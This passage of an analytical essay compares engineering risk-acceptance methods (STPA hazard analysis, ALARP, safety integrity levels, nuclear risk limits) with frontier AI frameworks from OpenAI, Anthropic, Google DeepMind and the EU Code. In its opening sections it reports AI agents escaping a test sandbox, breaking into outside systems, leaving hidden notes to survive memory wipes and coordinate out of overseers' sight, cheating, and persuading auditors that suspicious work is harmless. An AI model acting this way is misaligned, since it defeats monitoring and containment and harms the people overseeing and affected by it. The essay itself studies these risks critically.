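Such a table is easy to write after the event, but some of its entries were published beforehand. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, published in 2025, Simon Mylius listed agents creating unauthorised communication channels as a hazard, and staff shutting a system down too late as an unsafe control action. He also described an agent that hides notes in files it is allowed to edit, so that the notes survive when its memory is wiped. OpenAI later found that its agents' message boards often began similarly, when one agent left itself a note in an outside system and others found it.

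Comparable events had also occurred before. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR had recorded dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat. Epoch AI, a research group, argued the day after OpenAI's disclosure that earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had led people to expect models to be capable of such an attack, though the details would have been hard to predict.

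OpenAI had considered the hazard in the first row of the table. Its technical report lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks that the sandbox was meant to address, and the company had tested the sandbox. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Mylius's analysis covered the theft of a company's own code, not an attack on somebody else, and picking the right entries from a list of 18 hazards is easy once the accident has happened.

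A list of hazards might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. An analysis would have helped them only if it had specified in advance which findings required them to stop the run.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim also needs caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. It is more certain that the company already had such monitors and had not run them on these tests.

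OpenAI's remedy combines the two approaches. A level of capability still triggers this monitoring, but OpenAI chose the safeguard because it had found a specific way for the test environment to cause harm. It now requires the monitoring for every training run or evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

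### Published attempts on frontier AI

Mylius's study is one of several that apply these methods to advanced AI. He took a published safety-case sketch for an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and searched for events the sketch had not covered. He examined the instruction to shut the agent down, linked a late shutdown to twelve hazards, and traced one way the delay could happen, in which managers want to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.

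The comparison somewhat overstates STPA's advantage, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. He responds to the complaint that STPA is slow by citing a pilot study at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

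Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company modelled on public documents. They decided against fault trees because people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without a clear triggering event. They rejected FMEA because it deals with parts that fail one at a time, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent.

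Carlucci and colleagues instead used STPA and two related methods. With one of these, STECA, which checks early design documents for gaps, they found about 50 points where the published description of a company's controls was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents identified somebody who could widen a model's deployment, but mentioned a power to pause or restrict a model without identifying who held it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have filled such gaps without saying so publicly. Still, two months after their paper, OpenAI announced clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

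The STPA analysis identified a risk that a command to stop an agent may come after the damage, either because the warning sat in a queue or because the decision had to go through too many people. The other method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine. That analysis found that a company may replace a model overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. It also found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation, and so judges the code less independently.

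None of these problems involves a broken part, and a test of the model alone would not have found them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop works properly.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any of the problems occurs, and they expect other analysts would produce a different list. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, a practice Mylius hopes will make hazard analysis cheaper. However, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, and finds that the tool could issue a report with unresolved errors and that a doctored description of the system could steer the result.

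The most awkward limit for the critics is that Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no severity or likelihood estimates. Such estimates would require incident histories and monitoring records that only developers hold, and the team thought that basing them on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". The critics are right that capability tests don't estimate likelihood, but these hazard analyses don't either. They do identify events, causes and points where somebody could intervene. Turning those into probabilities requires a numerical risk model, and Carlucci and colleagues think nobody can yet build a sound one for loss of control.

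### A model with no fixed use

A more basic objection is that hazard analysis under safety standards begins with the intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that other companies also adapt the model for new sectors, which makes it hard to tell who is the producer and who is the user.

An AI model has no fixed use, so the usual approach is to analyse one deployment at a time. A car has no fixed journey either, so engineers list the situations in which people drive. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, provided the supplier writes down its assumptions and the car maker checks them. An AI developer could likewise state what access, tools and supervision its analysis assumes, and a hospital or bank would have to repeat the analysis if its own arrangements differed. Carlucci and colleagues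 maintain that applying their procedures to a specific deployment would mean changing only the inputs. Mylius expects that analysts could reuse much of the material, and suggests starting with the worst potential losses.

This answer seems sufficient for internal testing. The developer chooses the tasks, the tools and the network connections, and employs the people who watch the results. OpenAI didn't need to foresee every use of its prototype to analyse one set of tests in one environment.

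Hazard analysis is less satisfactory for a public chatbot. Analysts can study specific deployments, such as a tutoring service or an agent that handles payments, but their list will never be complete, and somebody who wants to do harm can look for a use that isn't on it. If the model's weights are downloadable, users can also remove the controls that analysts assumed would be in place. A capability test is useful in these cases because it can reveal a dangerous skill before anybody has thought of the setting where someone will use it.

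## Risk acceptance criteria in established safety engineering

To decide whether to go ahead, a company needs a risk acceptance criterion, which states how much risk it will tolerate. Even a flawless hazard analysis can't replace one. The third premise of the engineers' objection is that AI developers have not set such a criterion. Older industries have set them, with mixed success.

A risk acceptance criterion can be qualitative. For example, Ziosi and colleagues list the safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which a designer can check by examining the parts one at a time.

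Engineers set the criterion at the planning stage because designers need it to decide how much protection to build. Setting it early also makes it harder to choose a limit to suit the estimated risk. Suppose a company with no limit estimates that its new plant will have a fatal accident once every 3,000 years. It might then decide that one every 2,000 years is acceptable. If the company had already committed to no more than one every 10,000 years, it would have to improve the plant or openly change the limit.

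American nuclear engineers faced this difficulty around 1980, when many of them proposed numerical safety limits for a type of plant that was already running. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a RAND Corporation report by Solomon and Nelson (1982), reviewed about 90 of these proposals. It cites estimates of four to eight core melts, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Existing reactors would have failed some of the proposed limits, and Solomon and Nelson thought the owners should redesign any reactor that failed. But their own suggested range, one to ten core melts over the same period, included the estimates. They got this range by grouping the proposals they judged best, not by copying the estimates, although everybody involved knew roughly how the existing reactors would score.

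### How much risk, and to whom

Khlaaf and Myers West define risk tolerance as the amount of risk that a person or a society will withstand. Tolerance is an attitude, so it can be vague and can differ between neighbours. A risk threshold is a level set for making decisions, above which somebody must act and below which they may accept the risk. For example, a town may be broadly willing to live beside a chemical works, while the regulator will close the works if any resident's yearly chance of dying from it exceeds 1 in 10,000. The regulator could choose that figure without asking the town, but the figure would then reflect only what the regulator tolerates.

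Limits also differ in whose risk they cover. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person will die. Societal risk now usually means the probability of an event that kills many people. Suppose a dam gives each of the 1,000 people in the valley below it a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and a faulty power tool gives 1,000 users around the country the same risk. The individual risk is identical, and both cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year. But a dam failure would kill all 1,000 people at once, while the tool kills one person at a time, so only the dam poses a societal risk.

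Solomon and Nelson instead define societal risk as the sum of the risks to everybody affected, which makes the dam and the tool equal. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work Khlaaf and Myers West rely on, was interested in how a society values harm. He compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The two losses are equal under a purely societal accounting, but the single person's year is worse under an individual accounting, because each further day of disability counts for more than the last. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that autocracies and armies lean too far towards the societal accounting, and that democracies use a mixture of both.

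### Starr's limits for nuclear power

Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. He wanted society to set the limit on acceptable risk because he believed that acceptance depends on how people perceive and value a risk, which engineers cannot settle by calculation. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts moved from assessing risks to deciding which ones to accept.

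Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, suggested that a plant should never expose a person to more than a 10⁻⁴ chance of death per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people. He chose this level because people normally accept about as much risk in routine living. In his view, designers should aim much lower, at a target he gives as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)".

That target is inconsistent, because 0.1 deaths per million people is 10⁻⁷, ten times higher than 10⁻⁸. The error is in the abstract of Starr's own article, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat it by quoting him accurately. The figure of 0.1 per million is probably the mistake, since Solomon and Nelson also list his target as 10⁻⁸ and put it 10,000 times below his upper limit. A plant with an estimated risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would meet a target of 10⁻⁷ but fail one of 10⁻⁸.

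Starr deliberately left a wide gap between the target and the limit. Nobody could measure the risk from a nuclear plant directly, so engineers had to estimate it by analysing the design, and their estimate might be badly wrong. If they aimed for 10⁻⁸ and underestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the true risk would be 10⁻⁵, still below the limit. He also proposed that people living near a plant receive compensating benefits, paid for as part of its running costs, because they would bear most of the risk.

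Solomon and Nelson worried that a 10,000-fold gap could cancel out the benefit of having a number. The US nuclear regulator's advisory committee, which influenced the regulator's later safety goals, had proposed a limit for early deaths only five times higher than its goal. A gap this narrow gives designers clearer guidance, but it makes sense only if risk estimates are accurate to within a factor of five. Starr's wide gap better reflected the uncertainty, but a plant whose estimated risk fell in the middle of it would not be clearly acceptable or unacceptable.

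Starr's figures are a poor example of thresholds set through broad democratic deliberation, which is how Khlaaf and Myers West present them. The figures were the proposal of one engineer, who worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body.

### Tolerable risk and ALARP in Britain

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It invited comments, published them, and revised the document in 1992, after a second public inquiry had examined it.

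Officials and experts still wrote the limits, but HSE accepted that the final judgement also belonged to the people who bear the risk, partly because large projects change who bears it. A dam endangers the people living below it, while people much further away share the benefits. Engineers can calculate these risks and benefits, but they can't determine from the figures whether the distribution is fair.

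HSE calls a risk "acceptable" if people are prepared to take it largely as it is, and "tolerable" if they live with it in return for some benefit, provided somebody keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. The table lists HSE's limits for the yearly risk of death alongside its own everyday comparisons.

| Yearly chance of death | Everyday comparison | HSE's use of the figure |
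|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in the riskiest jobs in industries such as mining | The most a worker should bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | The most a member of the public should bear from an industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home | Broadly acceptable |
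| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | None; people treat it as negligible |

HSE would refuse a risk above the relevant limit and ask for no further precautions once a risk was small enough. Between these two levels, the operator must add safety measures until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British law favours safety here, because an operator can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

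Suppose 2,000 people live near a plant that gives each of them a 1-in-50,000 chance of dying each year. That is well within the limit for the public, but over twenty years the plant would kill 0.8 people on average. A £200,000 valve that halved the risk would prevent 0.4 deaths, which is £500,000 per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the owner has to fit the valve. A £400 million containment building that removed the remaining risk would cost £1 billion per death prevented, so the owner could refuse to build it.

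Under a simple threshold, the owner could have stopped before fitting the valve. ALARP removes the incentive to stop just below a limit. It also makes the limit's exact position less important, because the operator has to keep improving the plant whether the limit is set slightly higher or slightly lower. Its drawback is that someone must put a value on a life and estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk.

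### From a limit to an engineering requirement

Engineers need to turn a limit on deaths into reliability requirements for parts such as sensors. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, does this with safety integrity levels (SILs), which Feakins and colleagues compared to AI capability levels.

For example, a pressure vessel in a chemical plant could burst and kill a worker. HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year covers everything that might kill that worker on the job, so the company allows this one hazard a hundredth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If the vessel bursts, the worker has a one-in-five chance of being close enough to die. The company can therefore tolerate 0.00005 bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years, because 0.00005 × 0.2 = 0.00001.

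Without protection, the vessel would burst about once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A shutdown system that cuts off the supply when the pressure rises must prevent nearly all of these bursts. The largest share it can miss is

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 1 demand in 2,000. For systems that have to act only occasionally, the standard has four levels, each ten times stricter than the last. SIL 1 begins at a failure on 1 demand in 10, and SIL 4 ends at 1 in 100,000. SIL 3 covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the shutdown system falls in SIL 3. The company still has to meet the figure of 1 in 2,000, because a system that failed once in 1,200 demands would also be in SIL 3 but would allow too many bursts.

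Engineers call this traceability. Anyone who thinks the requirement is too strict can find the step they disagree with and work out the effect of changing it. If the worker is near the vessel only half as often as the company assumed, the shutdown system can fail twice as often. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten, independently of the electronics, the shutdown system can fail on 1 demand in 200, and SIL 2 is enough.

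### How far to trust the numbers

It is hard to show that a real system meets the requirement. To demonstrate by testing, with 95% confidence, that the shutdown system fails on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, its maker would need about 6,000 demands in a row without a failure. With one real demand every ten years, this would take 60,000 years. Engineers can instead simulate demands and use failure records for valves and sensors, but these methods work less well for software, which doesn't wear out and usually fails because of a design mistake.

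The standard therefore relies on stricter development methods at higher levels, as the car standard does. Engineers in the field have long criticised this use of SILs. By 2000, Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, was warning that standards derived and applied the levels inconsistently and that people misunderstood them. A deeper problem is that following the methods for SIL 3 is evidence of careful work but doesn't show that the software will fail only as often as SIL 3 allows. SILs still help a company to spend the most effort on the functions that matter most.

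The limits on risk are also less exact than they look. Among the proposals in Solomon and Nelson's review, the strictest limit on core melts was 9,000 times lower than the loosest. One proposal set the limit for individual risk at 1% of the yearly death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group, which gave one in a million. Another allowed a plant to add as much risk as the natural variation in background radiation across the country, or 20 in a million. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is no engineering basis for choosing between them. The popular figure of one in a million has an even less technical origin. Econlib, an economics website, traces it to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number essentially equivalent to zero.

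Solomon and Nelson found that none of the proposals dealt adequately with uncertain data. They proposed building error bands into the criterion, so that a plant would have to meet the limit at a stated level of confidence. They cite a best estimate of 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years from the *Reactor Safety Study*, an American analysis of 1975, and a figure eight times higher at 95% confidence. A reactor could therefore meet a limit of 1 core melt per 10,000 reactor-years on the best estimate but fail it at 95% confidence.

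A limit is still worth setting, even an arbitrary one, because once a company publishes it, other people can challenge it and check whether the company keeps to it. But critics can't expect a number to settle how safe is safe enough, because people who had studied the same reactors for years still disagreed by orders of magnitude.

### When the possible loss has no upper limit

Many risk analysts define risk as expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this meaning to the *Reactor Safety Study* and describes it as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines today. A limit on expected loss works well for pressure vessels, because a bursting vessel can kill only the people nearby, but it works badly if nobody can say how large the loss might be.

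Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. An accident that kills ten times as many people is five times less likely, so the chance is 1 in 50 for ten deaths and 1 in 250 for a hundred. The expected deaths from these three kinds of accident are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 a year. The figure doubles with each tenfold increase in deaths, so the total depends mostly on the largest accident the analyst decides to include, for which there is the least evidence. If accidents have no maximum size, the total has no limit, and the technology fails any criterion that caps expected deaths.

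Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single event could kill. An event with a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million that would kill everyone on Earth exposes each person to about the same risk as lightning. It would pass HSE's test for a broadly acceptable risk to an individual, even though it amounts to 800 expected deaths a year.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that all the major kinds of technological risk analysis use the same model, which combines objective probabilities with an objective measure of loss. He thinks the model can be challenged on philosophical grounds. Engineers have also tried to adapt or avoid it.

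Some of the nuclear proposals give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, for instance, makes an accident with 1,000 deaths count as nearly 4,000. Solomon and Nelson reject such weights as double counting if the analysis already includes indirect harms. When losses are unlimited, the weighting increases a total that was already too large to use.

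Another approach is to limit the frequency of accidents of a given size, rather than combine all accidents into one total. In 2001 the British regulator proposed that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills five million people could happen no more than once in 500 million years. This limit is clear, but no test or operating record could show that a new technology meets it.

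Qualitative criteria avoid the problem because they don't require such a figure. The rule that no single failure may cause loss of life applies whether the failure would kill one person or a million, and designers can often satisfy it by adding a second, independent safeguard. It doesn't cover two simultaneous failures or an attacker who disables both safeguards. The rule is therefore most useful against accidental breakdowns in systems whose parts engineers can list.

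HSE's first test goes further, because it allows a regulator to refuse an activity without calculating an expected loss if "the outcome [is] so unacceptable" that no benefit could justify it. The regulator must still decide which outcomes qualify. People can imagine almost any new technology leading to a disaster, and banning everything that conceivably could would rule out far too much. The regulator therefore also has to judge which routes to disaster are credible, which is a judgement about likelihood even without a number.

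## What current frameworks and laws say about acceptable risk

The British regulator's proposed limit for industrial accidents combines a severity with a frequency. Accidents that kill 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets a very similar severity but no frequency. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures and also sets no frequency.

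Without a frequency, the figures can't show whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The first risk is a million times greater, but the attack is catastrophic under the law in either case.

The closest thing to a probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on compliance with Californian and European law. The phrase rules out far-fetched scenarios but leaves open how likely a risk has to be before it is material. OpenAI's severity figure also differs slightly from California's, at more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed ten people and maimed 200 would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI gives its figure only as an example of severe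 harm.

The figures are still useful because they establish how large a harm developers' published frameworks must address. Adding a frequency would have forced the legislators to decide whether to limit the risk from each developer or the total risk to the public. If ten developers were each allowed to contribute to one such incident every 5,000 years, the public would face one every 500 years on average. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that no legislature had yet decided how much risk from AI to accept, and neither of these two laws sets an acceptable level.

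### Estimates and tiers in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as engineers do, by the probability and severity of harm. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission still offers the July 2025 version.

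*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a procedure that at first looks like the one in the engineering standards. A developer identifies the systemic risks, develops scenarios for each, estimates the risk, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the developer has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

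Measure 3.4 of the Code requires the estimate to cover both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact", or a range of percentages combined with a range of losses in euros. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, from AI Frontiers, describes this as a major advance over what companies currently do.

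Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the developer then uses risk tiers to help judge whether risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The developer may add risk estimates to them but doesn't have to. It must use tiers for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For these, a company could use a yearly probability limit, as nuclear engineers do, only in addition to capability tiers. For other risks, it may replace the tiers with another kind of criterion.

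Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% to 0.5% chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack costing €1 billion to €5 billion, which gives an expected loss of €1 million to €25 million a year. The developer's lowest tier for biology is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and the model falls short of it. The developer has followed both measures, but the tier does not indicate whether a 0.5% chance is too high.

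The Code connects the two steps loosely. The decision must take the risk analysis into account, so a developer couldn't estimate a 20% chance of disaster and then ignore it. It must also include a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. The provision most useful to the critics requires the developer to justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the total risk, is acceptable, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. To do this properly, a company would have to explain what it means by acceptable.

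That explanation goes to the EU's AI Office, which gets the unredacted framework and a report on each model, but the public may see much less. OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* a publicly available summary, and the full version could include a tolerated probability. So the critics can fairly claim only that developers publish no such figure.

Some of the Code's drafters knew well that capability and risk are different. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups and later led the review that calls capability thresholds a proxy for risk. The drafters also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data don't yet allow to be fully assessed. They seem to have asked for risk estimates because these are worth having, but based the tiers on capabilities because those are easier to measure.

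A template that METR wrote for companies following the Code has the same structure. It defines an "unacceptable" tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the suggested tier for cyber offence if it can carry out attacks autonomously. A company can use this to determine when it needs safeguards, but how good they must be depends on what counts as "adequate".

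### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept a risk

Under its published rule, OpenAI won't deploy a model if the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four risks named in the Code. It is still working out how to assess the fourth, harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release can address better than testing beforehand.

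OpenAI makes risk estimates, where practicable, by sorting models into tiers according to what they could do alone or help a person do. In the second of its three CBRN tiers, a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In the third, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions contain no probabilities or expected losses.

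The difference from engineering is clearest in the safety margin. Starr's margin was the gap between the risk that designers aimed for and the risk that a plant must never exceed. OpenAI's example of a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever the company can't rule out that it has. This is a sensible precaution against weak tests, but it gives no protection if the threshold is in the wrong place or if the safeguards for models that cross it let too many attacks through.

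OpenAI considers likelihood and severity when it sets priorities. It concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, and gives biological tests priority because the harm could be greater. It gives nuclear weapons less attention because an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. An engineer would recognise this as the beginning of a risk assessment, but OpenAI doesn't state how much biological risk would be acceptable.

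Google DeepMind also explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff write a safety case arguing that they have reduced the risk far enough for an external launch, and a governance body judges the argument. The company has not published a probability that the argument must meet, so Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to deriving the target from the safety case applies here.

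A criterion can be clear without a figure, so the lack of one doesn't prove the critics right. The rule that no single failure may cause loss of life contains no figure, yet two engineers who applied it to the same design would usually reach the same answer. But people could disagree completely about whether a model's residual risk is at an "acceptable level" without any of them having made a mistake.

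Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) falls between the two. It recommends that every developer whose model reaches the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical or biological weapons, make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. This criterion concerns the likelihood of harm, not the model's capability, so the third premise is too strong if it means that developers have no risk criterion.

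Anthropic doesn't specify whether "significantly" refers to a proportional or an absolute increase in risk. If the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, it doubles, whereas a rise from 10% to 11% is proportionally much smaller but adds 10,000 times as much risk. Anthropic expects to meet the criterion continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

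### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise more in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version listed the safeguards that each capability level would require to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. It never expressed the acceptable level as a number, but its promise to stay within that level didn't depend on what other companies did.

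The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December, explains that the company did so because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

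A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a careful company has 60% of all users and a careless one has 40%. If everybody used the careful company's model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1%, and if everybody used the careless company's, it would be 1%. Assuming that risk is proportional to use, the total is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%.

If the careful company withdraws to keep to its own acceptable level of risk and all its users move to the other company, the total risk rises to 1%, more than double what it would be if the careful company stayed.

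The answer changes if the careful company's presence makes its rival hurry. Suppose competition leads the careless company to skip tests, raising its risk from 1% to 2.5%, and that its risk would return to 1% without a competitor. With both companies in the market, the total risk is 0.06% + 1% = 1.06%, slightly more than the 1% if the careful company left. The two totals are equal when the careless company's risk under competition is about 2.35%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether Anthropic was right to drop its promise therefore depends partly on which effect is stronger, and neither the policy nor the essay measures either effect.

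Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the promise. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could largely automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay as long as necessary. But it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met.

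### Residual risk in words

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has criticised frontier safety frameworks for leaving residual risk unstated. In these frameworks, companies specify which safeguards they will apply at a threshold, but not how much danger they expect to remain.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced with version 3.0, partly address this criticism. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and the riskier internal ones. For each threat, it has to describe the capabilities and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

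Anthropic (2026), in the policy's version history, describes these as reports that "quantify risk". In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic summarised its conclusions in words:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an important organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up dangerous progress | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
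| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings are hard to interpret without a scale. For new weapons, Anthropic has in mind damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Suppose such an attack would kill 20 million people. If "low" means a yearly chance of 1 in a million, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year, but if it means 1 in 1,000, the toll is 20,000. Most people would call both probabilities low, and many would accept the first but not the second.

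The February report gives one number. Anthropic prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by 50%. It says the expected harm from the sabotage would then be about half that of the catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a starting probability that Anthropic doesn't give. A 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance and 5 percentage points to a 10% chance.

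By August, Anthropic had made the argument more detailed by making separate claims about the danger from misaligned models (models with goals their developers didn't intend). It called severe misalignment that is present in all settings and undetected "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. This resembles the way an engineer multiplies the chance of a fault by the chance that the protection fails, but the words allow a wide range of results. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of an undetected and uncontained problem is 0.01 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. With 5% and 55%, which fit the words about as well, it is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 1 in 44. Anthropic also claimed that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, which would lower both results by an unstated amount.

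Risk ratings expressed in words can still show whether the assessed risk is rising or falling. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" in its August report, citing recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The rating for known weapons also seems to have risen, from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low, but still not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic may have been right to release that model anyway, but it has not published a rating at which it would have refused.

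Outside reviewers have begun to check the ratings. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research and that the argument had significant problems with rigour. METR later reviewed the same part of the August report with much more access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

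METR's second finding is useful evidence for the engineers, because it shows that an informed reviewer could be fairly confident about the level of risk while unsure about the capability threshold. Capability thresholds merge these two questions, so a developer that looked only at the threshold would have been less sure what to do than one that had assessed the risk directly. The finding is also evidence that people can say something useful about risk itself, though agreeing that a risk is "low" is much easier than agreeing on a number.

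In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and continuing left the company able to do beneficial things. This is an acceptance criterion, but a weaker one than Britain's ALARP rule. Suppose a product brings benefits worth £100 million a year and causes expected harm of £10 million, and a safeguard costing £1 million would halve the harm. The product passes a cost-benefit test even without the safeguard, but ALARP would require the company to fit it. Anthropic publishes plans for improving its safeguards, but describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

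Starr would also have objected to Anthropic carrying out the test itself. Anthropic estimates the risk, values the benefits and decides whether the benefits justify the risk. The benefits it counts include its own influence over the rest of the industry. Outside review helps more with estimating the risk than with valuing the benefits, which Starr thought experts should not do for everybody else.

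### Marginal risk and its baseline

A company that can't or won't say how much total risk is acceptable can instead assess how much risk its own model adds, known as the model's marginal risk. This approach is appealing because a model that explains harmful information already found in any library doesn't make the world more dangerous. The estimate depends on what the company compares its model with, and current frameworks use several baselines.

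| Where the comparison appears | Baseline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
| The EU Code's exemption from its security commitment | Any more capable model with downloadable weights |
| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis | The risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose |

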